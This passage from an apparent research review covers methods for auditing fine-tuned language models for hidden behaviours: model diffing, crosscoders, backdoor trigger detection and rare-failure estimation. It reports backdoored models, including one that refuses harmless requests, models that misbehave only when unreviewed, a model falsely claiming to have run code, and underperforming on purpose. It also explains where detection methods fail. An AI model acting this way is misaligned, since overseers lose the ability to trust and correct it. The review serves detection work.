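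Mixing in unrelated data had no consistent effect here, although it weakened the trace considerably in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. In eight comparisons with activation oracles, it made the behaviour harder to find in two, made it easier to find in two and made little difference in four.

Comparing a model with its ancestor generally revealed more than reading it alone. But for the Italian-food models, the oracles' performance was about the same across versions when they read the model alone and varied widely when they read the difference, so the comparison may partly have picked up traces of the training method. Szablewski and colleagues add that many real models have no natural reference to compare with.

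Planting a behaviour can also damage a model. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, re-examined 19 of these models and found two that gave false cake facts equally often, about 71% of the time, although one also repeated itself in ordinary conversation. The logit lens found relevant words more often in the other. Across all 19, it worked better on models that had kept more of their general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76. Careless planting can therefore make a behaviour harder to find as well as easier. But staying close to the base model didn't always help. In a new set of models with biases in medical reasoning, it made a racial bias easier to find and a gender bias harder to find.

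Wang and colleagues recommend training on pairs of better and worse answers instead of demonstrations. They advise against routinely adding chat data, because it changed how their models wrote out their reasoning. They also suggest averaging the finished model with its base:

merged weights = (1 − q) × base weights + q × fine-tuned weights

In one example with q = 0.8, the merged model kept its bias at full strength while becoming more like the base model in other ways. But merging only multiplies the change in each weight matrix by q, so the singular directions of that change stay the same. Merging therefore doesn't make the test harder for a method that reads those directions.

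### Behaviours that nobody planted

Researchers have tested a few methods on both planted and natural behaviours. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) train a model on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour but change only a small, random share of its parameters. A model that already has the behaviour should pick it up more easily than a control does.

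Researchers planted five behaviours that appear only when the system prompt implies that nobody reviews the answers, and trained a control model for each. Ten prompting tricks failed to distinguish the models with planted behaviours from their controls. After the researchers fine-tuned 5% of the parameters, the model with the planted behaviour showed it more than its control did in all five pairs.

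They then tested Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sometimes claims to have run code it hadn't run. When trained to make such false claims using 5% of the trainable parameters, the model reached 64% of the score it reached using all of them. The figure was 0% for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs, neither of which an earlier search had found in this model. The result is encouraging, but outbursts and drug advice might be harder to teach simply because safety training discourages them. An auditor also has to suspect a behaviour before testing for it this way.

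In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for the causes of natural, rather than planted, behaviours by editing prompts. An AI agent searches a model's answers for something unexpected, changes one thing in the prompt and samples 30 new answers. For example, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 answers. When the agent renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30.

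The researchers used thousands of such experiments to test activation oracles, sparse autoencoders and a tool that describes activations in sentences. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 a conversation and a proposed edit, and asked it to predict whether the edit would change the behaviour. None of the three tools improved its predictions or those of models from OpenAI and Google.

Karvonen and colleagues' explanation is that a planted behaviour often shows up as a concept that is out of place, such as a secret word that appears nowhere in the prompt. A natural behaviour usually has its cause in the prompt, so the cause doesn't stand out. The sentences describing activations often mentioned both the cause and the behaviour, but stated the link between them for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered.

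The task was also different, since it involved predicting the effect of an edit rather than naming a hidden behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues didn't compare models, and their tools could only read activations from one model. They excluded steering and activation patching because these come too close to running the experiment. The null result is therefore weak evidence about contrasts, and the edits that revealed the causes were contrasts between two prompts.

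## Behaviours that cancel because both sides share them

Model diffing works well on planted behaviours because researchers add them to only one of the two models, so they remain when one model is subtracted from the other. But many unwanted behaviours come from pretraining, so the base model and its fine-tuned version both have them, and the subtraction cancels them out.

### What subtraction removes

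For any token, we can write each model's activation as a part s that both models share plus a part of its own:

base model: h = s + a

fine-tuned model: h′ = s + a′

difference: h′ − h = a′ − a

A comparison between two models leaves out whatever they share, however large it is and however much it affects the answer. This includes rates of behaviour. If both models give a harmful answer to 12% of medical questions, and fine-tuning has taught one of them to open some answers with "Great question", the comparison will show the new opening but not the harmful answers.

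| Behaviour | Base model | Fine-tuned model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opens with "Great question" | 0% | 5% | +5 points |
| Gives a harmful answer | 12% | 12% | 0 |

The harmless habit tops the list, and the harmful answers don't appear on it. Even if fine-tuning had raised the rate of harmful answers to 14%, they would still rank second.

Two equal averages can also hide a real change. If the base model gave its harmful answers mostly to questions about drugs and the fine-tuned model mostly to questions about surgery, both could have a harmful-answer rate of 12%. Comparing the answers question by question would reveal the change.

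An autoencoder trained on the difference in activations never receives the shared component s. A crosscoder does receive it, but researchers usually examine only the latents exclusive to one model.

What cancels depends on the kind of pair:

- Two prompts hide whatever both need, such as the parts of the model that handle English grammar or recognise the task.
- Two models hide what both learned earlier. With a base model and its fine-tuned version, that includes any prejudice or false belief from pretraining. With two successive releases, it also includes any flattery that entered an earlier release and stayed at the same level.
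- Two checkpoints hide what the model learned before the first one. Bayazit and colleagues started at about step 500 of Pythia's training. A latent that formed at step 200 and kept the same effect would score one third at each of their three checkpoints, with no sign of when it formed.

### Old circuits in fine-tuned models

Cancellation is harder to recognise when fine-tuning keeps an old mechanism but improves it or uses it in new situations. Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, studied a task in which a text places objects in seven boxes and the model completes a sentence such as "Box F contains the". They found 72 attention heads in Llama-7B that match the whole model's accuracy when every other head is fixed at its average output. They then kept the same 72 heads in three fine-tuned versions.

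| Model | Fine-tuned on | Accuracy of whole model | Accuracy with 72 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | – | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna-7B | Conversations | 67% | 65% |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, with LoRA | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, without LoRA | 82% | 72% |

The old circuit accounts for 88% to 97% of the fine-tuned models' accuracy, while random sets of heads of the same size scored about zero. To locate the improvement, the researchers copied head outputs from the arithmetic models into Llama on the same prompts. Copying only the heads that fetch the object's name was enough to match the arithmetic models' accuracy. As with any restored activation, the improvement may start in earlier layers.

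This cross-model patching can explain only the 16 points that fine-tuning added. Explaining the 66% that Llama already scored took a separate search inside that model. Calling it "the same circuit" is a slight simplification, because a fresh search in each arithmetic model found 175 heads, including nearly all of the original 72. Prakash and colleagues report that the added heads do the same jobs.

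Llama was already fairly good at this task. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, chose mathematical tasks that the original models did badly, and tracked the circuits through fine-tuning. The components stayed much the same, but the connections between them changed at two to three times the rate of the components. Part of that gap arises because a component counts as part of the circuit as long as any one of its connections does. Still, a list of components could look unchanged even after fine-tuning has changed how they connect.

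### Reused directions and reused mechanisms

Reasoning models often backtrack, abandoning one line of thought to try another. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) ran the base model Llama-3.1-8B and a reasoning model made from it on the same reasoning texts. For each model, they computed a direction by averaging the activations from shortly before the backtracking and subtracting the overall average. The two directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.74. Adding either one to the reasoning model made it backtrack more, but neither made the base model backtrack.

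A researcher who compared only the directions would probably call this one shared and miss the important change, which is in how later layers respond to it. The evidence comes from a single pair of models, and the direction also appears in many places where no backtracking follows, so it is at most one part of the mechanism. Hu and colleagues similarly found that hesitation relies largely on base-model computation.

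Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tested reuse by trying to rebuild the reasoning model from its base:

1. The base model writes the answer, and the reasoning model processes the same text.
2. Where the two prefer different next tokens, a small autoencoder on the reasoning model's activations picks one of 5 to 15 kinds of reasoning step.
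3. The researchers add a vector for that kind of step to the base model, which then writes the token.

They measured how much of the difference in accuracy this hybrid recovers:

share recovered = (hybrid − base) / (reasoning model − base)

For one 32-billion-parameter reasoning model trained by reinforcement learning, the base model solved 69.5% of school mathematics problems, the hybrid 95.5% and the reasoning model 97.2%, so the hybrid recovered 94% of the gap between the other two. For a reasoning model of the same size trained to imitate another model's reasoning, the base solved 69.4%, the hybrid 78.4% and the reasoning model 97.6%, so the hybrid recovered 32%. Averaged over mathematics benchmarks, the hybrids recovered about 76% of the gap in the four pairs that used reinforcement learning and about a tenth in the four that used imitation.

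Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use mechanisms it already has, while imitation adds new ones. Random vectors of the same length made the hybrid worse than the base model, so the recovery can't come only from the reasoning model's help with timing. The low figures for imitation are less conclusive, because the researchers may have failed to find the right vectors.

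Ward and colleagues studied one of the imitation pairs, where the hybrid recovered almost nothing. Both results make sense if the base model has the direction but lacks the later steps that turn it into backtracking. In that case, fine-tuning reused a representation but not a complete mechanism.

*Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (2026) argues that reasoning training reorganises how activations develop over a whole answer. The trained model could still be reusing old steps in a different order and with different timing.

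### Reading a fine-tuned model with an old dictionary

Another way to look for reuse is to apply the base model's sparse autoencoder to the fine-tuned model. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*, found that this worked about as well as an autoencoder trained on the chat model for Mistral-7B and a small Qwen model. It failed on the first Gemma 2B, whose weights had changed more than usual in chat training, and on tokens with extremely large activations, which were fewer than 1% of the total. Adapting the Mistral autoencoder fixed the failure on these tokens with 5 million tokens of training, compared with 800 million for training from scratch. *DLM-Scope* (2026) reports similar transfer in a model that writes by filling in masked tokens, except at the deepest layer tested.

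In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) tested six pairs of base and chat models. Moving from web text to chats raised the variance left unexplained by the base model's dictionary by about 5%, and moving from the base model to the chat model added only 2% to 3%. On the tokens where the two models' activations differed most, only 10% to 50% of the latents active in either model were active in both, although the dictionary still described the chat model's activations fairly well. They conclude that fine-tuning mostly changes when existing latents fire. Some of this turnover may involve weak latents near the cut-off, since the dictionary keeps exactly 100 latents per token.

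In a test on refusal, the 64 latents that harmful requests raised most in each model had only five in common. A direction built from the chat model's 64 latents strongly affected whether that model refused. But its cosine similarity to the full refusal direction was only 0.51, so those latents leave most of the full direction undescribed, and some of the rest could be new to the chat model.

Good average reconstruction is weak evidence that nothing new has appeared. If a new concept is active on one token in 1,000 and accounts for 10% of the variance there, missing it lowers the total variance explained by only 0.01 percentage points. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found that base and chat dictionaries for Gemma reconstructed activations about equally well overall. Yet the base dictionary was noticeably worse at representing refusal, a behaviour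 that chat training had taught. Its version of the refusal direction had a cosine similarity of 0.86 with the original, compared with 0.98 for the chat dictionary. Squaring these gives the share of the direction captured, 74% and 96%.

### Why a crosscoder can't date a concept

Suppose a base model has a concept for "I can't know this", and chat training extends it to one more kind of question.

| Question | Concept in base model | Concept in chat model |
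|---|---|---|
| Who will win the next election? | Active | Active |
| What is the price of gold today? | Inactive | Active |

A crosscoder computes a single strength per latent for both models, so one latent can't be on in the chat model and off in the base model for the same token. It can describe the table with a shared latent for the election question and a second latent for the gold question, which has a norm of 0 in the base model and 1 in the chat model. If chat training had created a new concept that was active only on the gold question, that concept would get the same two norms.

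Latent scaling doesn't separate the two cases either. It checks for the concept only on tokens where the latent fires, and the base model doesn't use the concept on those tokens. Minder and colleagues noted in 2025 that there was still no conclusive evidence that fine-tuning mainly repurposes old abilities.

The researcher can also compare the exclusive latent's direction in the chat model with the base directions of shared latents, and a close match suggests reuse. Steering the base model with the exclusive latent's direction shows whether the later steps exist there too. Lindsey and colleagues suggest running both models through the base dictionary and listing the latents that fire only in the fine-tuned one. They suspect a crosscoder is the better choice when fine-tuning uses a larger share of the total computation. They also suspect reuse in the shared latents whose directions disagree.

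*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) freezes a dictionary from before fine-tuning, so that any change in the latents comes from the model and not from retraining the dictionary. But a frozen dictionary has no latent for a new concept, so the concept would appear as reconstruction error or as an odd mixture of old latents.

### Choosing a different reference

The obvious remedy is to compare with something that lacks the behaviour. For the prompt "The Colosseum is in", Heimersheim and Nanda suggest using the same sentence in Italian to find what depends on the language, or a sentence about the Louvre to find what depends on the landmark. Each comparison reveals something that the others cancel, but it requires another set of runs, and someone has to think of the property first. Replacing activations with zeros needs no second prompt and can reveal the shared components,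 but it doesn't show which property mattered.

When comparing models, an auditor can use an earlier reference, such as the base model instead of the previous release. This recovers everything learned between the two, but makes the list of differences longer. When comparing checkpoints, the earliest possible reference is the untrained network. Almost everything the model has learned then counts as a difference, so the comparison no longer narrows the search.

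Comparison with an unrelated model can recover some of what a model learned in pretraining. The table adds an unrelated model to the earlier example and splits the harmful answers by where the original model learned them.

| Behaviour | Fine-tuned | Its base | Unrelated model | Minus base | Minus unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answer learned from one developer's data | 12% | 12% | 1% | 0 | +11 |
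| Harmful answer learned from common web text | 12% | 12% | 12% | 0 | 0 |
| "Great question" | 5% | 0% | 3% | +5 | +2 |

The second row may be common in practice. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (Chen, Merullo and colleagues, 2025) found that small and large language models represent information in very similar ways, and that a linear map plus a constant can carry latents from one to another. The reference model also has to be unrelated to the model being studied. Jiralerspong and Bricken's Chinese Communist Party latent would probably have cancelled if they had compared Qwen with the DeepSeek model, which is built on a Qwen model. Comparing unrelated models also produces false alarms. Hu and colleagues caution that many latents reserved for one model turn out to represent shared concepts.

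Comparing several pairs of models helps show when a behaviour arose. If it appears when a model is compared with an unrelated model but not with its own base model, it probably came from pretraining. Using several pairs also guards against generalising from one kind of training. From the imitation pairs alone, Venhoff and colleagues might have concluded that reasoning training always adds new mechanisms. A behaviour that every available model shares still cancels in every pair. Each added model also takes more compute. Hu and colleagues estimate that training small dictionaries on every layer of a 7-billion-parameter model takes about 10¹⁹ operations, and that training crosscoders on a pair takes twice as many.

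Studying one model directly avoids the problem. If 12% of a model's answers to medical questions are harmful, an auditor who grades 1,000 answers will find about 120 harmful ones and can estimate the rate to within about two percentage points. This takes little effort, but the auditor has to suspect the behaviour and have a reliable way to grade it. Finding the cause inside the model is harder. Dupre la Tour and Mossing found causes in a single model by contrasting harmful answers with harmless ones, which recovers inherited causes but cancels whatever both kinds of answer need. Reading the model's whole dictionary cancels nothing, but the auditor then has to search through millions of latents again.

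Some of this work needs doing only once per base model, since every fine-tuned version starts with the base model's behaviours. Each version still needs its own check for old mechanisms that now operate in new situations.

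## Behaviours that the chosen inputs and instruments miss

Subtraction keeps a behaviour that only one of the two models has, but an investigator can still miss it. The chosen text may never trigger the behaviour, or the method may be unable to detect it.

### Conditions that the text never meets

Suppose a fine-tuned model misbehaves only when a text mentions a particular company, and one text in 10,000 mentions it. The chance that a random sample of n texts never mentions the company is (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ.

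| Texts in the sample | Chance of missing the condition |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 90% |
| 10,000 | 37% |
| 30,000 | 5% |

Diff Mining and the Activation Difference Lens normally use the first two sizes. Diff Mining also covers only the first 30 tokens of each text, and the Activation Difference Lens only the first five, so both miss a company that is first mentioned in the second paragraph.

Including one text that meets the condition may not be enough, because averaging can hide its effect. If the condition shifts the activations by 50 units on one text in 10,000, the average shift is 0.005. A formatting habit that shifts every text by 0.1 would have an average shift 20 times as large. Counting can hide rare effects too. A token that rises at all 30 positions of a single text gets a Diff Mining score of 30 out of a possible 30,000.

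These figures hold only if the behaviour leaves no trace on other text, but it often does. One of the models that Petrowitsch and colleagues trained with a whale backdoor never mentioned whales in tests without the trigger, yet Diff Mining still ranked a whale word first. The backdoor made up a fifth of that model's training examples, so a rarer one would probably leave a weaker trace.

Kempf and colleagues investigated why they had missed the model that assumes its user is a woman. The fine-tuning had worked, since the model did make the assumption when asked what to wear to a wedding. But a language model judged only 57 of their 1,000 prompts likely to reveal it. They drew 200 more answers to each of the 57 from the fine-tuned model and the model it was compared with. Each assumed a female user in fewer than 7% of its answers, with no significant difference between the two. The result was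 the same for 513 of the most suitable prompts from a pool of nearly 20,000. More prompts from the same source would therefore have helped little, but a few dozen like the wedding question might have been enough. The grading was also unreliable. Two answers advised modest dress "especially for women", and the judge counted the phrase as an assumption about the user in one but as neutral in the other.

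### Zero failures in 2,000 runs

Even on the right prompt, a behaviour may be too rare to show up. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) gives the example of a Qwen3-8B model fine-tuned to write secure code. When prompted for one line that compares two secret tokens, the model fails if it writes an ordinary equality test, because the time the test takes can leak information about the secret.

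Two thousand runs typically produce no failures in either the fine-tuned model or its base. Seeing no failures in n runs only puts an upper limit on the failure rate, about 3/n at 95% confidence, or 0.15% here. At that rate, a million runs would produce 1,500 failures. Seeing no failures in either model also doesn't show whether fine-tuning made them rarer. It took a few hundred thousand runs to determine that by counting failures directly.

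Reichherzer and colleagues found a cheaper way, which amplifies the difference between two models' logits, as Goodfire's method does, but in the opposite direction. They start at the fine-tuned model, move back to the base model and continue past it until failures are common. If one step is the distance from the fine-tuned model to the base model, then

rate in fine-tuned model ≈ rate after k steps × e^(−k × slope)

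After 5.5 steps, 124 of 1,024 runs (12%) failed. If the log of the failure rate rose by 1.5 per step, for example, the fine-tuned model would fail about once in 32,000 runs and the base model about once in 7,000. The researchers estimate this slope by averaging how fast the log probability of each of the 124 failures rises with the number of steps. Across 41 test cases, 37 estimates were within a factor of three of the rate found by direct counting.

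The method works for rates as low as about one in 100,000, using roughly 1,000 graded answers. But someone has to specify the prompt and the failure first, so the method can't discover behaviours that nobody suspected.

### Comparisons that start from the trigger

An investigator who knows the condition can write prompts that meet it. In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) ran a clean Qwen3-8B model and backdoored versions of it on the same triggered prompts. They passed both sets of activations through one sparse autoencoder and ranked the latents by how much their average strength differed between the clean and backdoored models. Five latents were in the top ten for at least two of three backdoors. They then tested steering with each of these five on four other backdoors.

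| Backdoor | Largest drop in success from suppressing one latent | Highest rate from amplifying one latent without the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses harmless requests | 100% | 39% |
| Gives unsafe advice for one country | 81% | 78% |
| Misjudges sentiment (LoRA) | 96% | 91% |
| Misjudges sentiment (direct weight edit) | 42% | 30% |

Each figure is the best of five, so it overstates the typical effect. Different latents also worked best on different backdoors. Still, the latents came from other backdoors with different behaviours, so the large effects in the first three rows suggest some shared mechanism.

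The search requires a known trigger. Anyone who knows the trigger can type it in and see what the model does, so the comparison helps explain or suppress a backdoor more than it helps find one. Guessing the trigger is impractical because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 125 trillion possible three-token triggers.

In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) looked for a way around this. They planted up to eight backdoors in each of six models, each with a trigger of three unusual words. For instance, "Jugaad Utepils Sisu" made a model continue in French. They then removed one backdoor at a time by training the model to ignore its trigger. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the German backdoor or the ones that control capital letters also suppressed the French one, while further training on ordinary text without triggers did not suppress it.

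A defender could therefore plant backdoors, remove them and hope that an attacker's unknown backdoor disappears too. But backdoors that produced a fixed sentence, such as "MY NAME IS BOB", still worked almost every time after the researchers removed other kinds of backdoor. Without the attacker's trigger, the defender can't check whether the removal succeeded.

Bouger and colleagues explain the transfer by measuring how far each removal shifts the activations of every attention head and MLP on triggered prompts. Removals that shift these activations by similar amounts tend to suppress the same backdoors. The measure leaves out direction, so two removals that shift activations in opposite directions could look identical.

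### Many small changes and one large one

A ranked list suits a change that is concentrated in a few latents. Suppose fine-tuning alters 1,000 latents, each of which adds 0.003 to the logit of a harmful answer. Together they add 3, which multiplies the answer's odds by about 20. If another latent adds 0.5 to the logit of a bullet point, it ranks above every latent that contributes to the harmful answer.

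Something similar happens in real fine-tuning. Earlier work proposed that direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse texts, makes models less toxic by reducing the activity of a few "toxic" neurons. Yang, Sondej and colleagues tested this on four models in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024). In the original model, they took the 256 neurons whose output most resembles a direction for toxic text and set them to their average values after DPO. They then did the same with all the neurons whose contribution had moved away from toxicity, a little over half of the total.

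| Model | Share of DPO's effect: 256 neurons | Share of DPO's effect: over half of all neurons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 24% | 121% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3% | 85% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2% | 94% |
| Mistral-7B | 16% | 117% |

Shares above 100% are possible because the remaining neurons moved towards toxicity and partly cancelled the effect. The 256 were the most toxic neurons, not the ones that changed most, so ranking by change might have done better. But no neuron's output direction changed much (the cosine similarity before and after DPO was 0.99), and the reduction came from small shifts in how strongly neurons fired across the whole network.

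A large harmless change can also hide a small serious one. For the model that assumes a female user, the methods of Kempf and colleagues returned a full list of real differences, including shorter answers, repetition and invented facts, but all were side effects of the fine-tuning. The researchers also compared two releases of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite by finding the tokens where their predictions differed most, relative to the uncertainty in each release's predictions. In one case, one release put double dollar signs around a formula and the other used single ones. Formatting differences like this score highly because each model assigns nearly all the probability to its own version.

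One remedy is to learn what ordinary fine-tuning changes and discount it. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, measures how strongly the change in a model's early layers responds to each token in the vocabulary. Two unrelated, harmless fine-tunes of the same base model ranked the tokens much alike, with a correlation of 0.78, so the raw ranking mostly reflects the base model. Khilar therefore compares each token's score with its scores in about five harmless fine-tunes:

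standard score = (score in suspect − average in harmless fine-tunes) / their standard deviation

| Token | Suspect | Harmless average | Standard deviation | Standard score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the" | 9.2 | 9.0 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| "ledger" | 4.1 | 3.0 | 0.2 | 5.5 |

The numbers in the table are invented, but one of the real triggers was "Quartz ledger:", and the method ranked "ledger" first among 49,152 tokens. It identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors planted in two small models. It needs no triggered text and never runs the suspect model, so it doesn't matter how rarely the condition occurs in ordinary text. But Khilar didn't test models much above a billion parameters, and the training task was artificial. The backdoor also still worked 97% of the time after the examined weights were restored to their original values, so the method finds a trace of the trigger rather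 than the mechanism that responds to it.

The correlation of 0.78 is also a reason not to rely on overlap alone when interpreting the study by Mahmoud and colleagues. Several fine-tunes of one base model may change the same latents whether or not they contain a backdoor, so the steering results are the better evidence.

### What a method cannot register

A dictionary omits whatever it fails to reconstruct. The BatchTopK crosscoder trained by Minder and colleagues failed to reconstruct about 12% of the variance, so it could entirely miss a change responsible for 0.5% of the variance.

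Methods that return lists of words work poorly when a behaviour has no characteristic word. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a harmful-compliance backdoor that added numbered steps, bold headings and code to the answers, along with material on whatever each request was about, so they had to search for refusal words instead. Deliberately doing badly on a test has no characteristic words either. Kocher and colleagues cite a 2025 exercise in which auditors had to work out which of five models were underperforming on purpose, and on which tests. The auditors classified only one model correctly.

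Comparing whole answers avoids this problem, provided that the behaviour occurs in them, as harmful advice did when Kempf and colleagues detected it.

A comparison of weights misses changes in any matrices it leaves out. One older approach ranks words by how far fine-tuning moved their embeddings. Khilar kept the embeddings fixed during fine-tuning, so every word would score zero on those models. The weight method that Petrowitsch and colleagues tested examines only matrices that write to the residual stream, so it misses changes in the matrices that read from it.

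People can also train models so that particular comparisons fail, and no method in the November 2026 study by Petrowitsch and colleagues passed every such test.

### Reading an empty list

An empty list means only that this comparison found nothing with these inputs and this instrument. Kempf and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluation checks the differences a method reports but can't show whether the method missed others. Jiralerspong and Bricken call their crosscoder a useful first step, not an infallible way to find every behaviour exclusive to one model. A list that does contain differences can also be incomplete. Diff Mining's list for the model with 52 hidden beliefs may show no sign of up to two thirds of them.

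Varying the reference text helps with conditions that somebody can think of in advance, such as a particular language, but not with a trigger made of three random words. If one web page in 10,000 is in Spanish, a random sample of 1,000 pages will probably contain no Spanish, so it's better to use 100 texts in each of ten languages, including Spanish. It's best to rank the differences separately for each language, because pooling all 1,000 texts would shrink a Spanish-only effect to a tenth of its size.

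A second comparison method helps most when it fails for different reasons from the first. Suppose each of two methods misses 30% of hidden behaviours. If their misses are independent, the two together miss only 9%, but if they miss the same behaviours, the second method adds nothing. When the harmful-compliance backdoor was trained with LoRA, for example, the activation and output methods, which both used ordinary text, missed a change in refusals that the weight method detected.

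An auditor can also plant a known behaviour of similar rarity in a copy of the model and run the same comparison. If the comparison misses the planted behaviour, an empty list for the original model is only weak evidence that it has no such behaviours. Finding the planted behaviour makes that evidence stronger, but only for behaviours that resemble the planted one.

No combination of methods can rule out every hidden behaviour. Khilar cites proofs that, in certain kinds of network and under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone who sets the weights directly can plant a backdoor that no efficient auditor could detect by examining the weights. The proofs don't cover an attacker who can influence the network only through fine-tuning data, and Khilar cites an argument that backdoors installed that way can be reconstructed from the weights.
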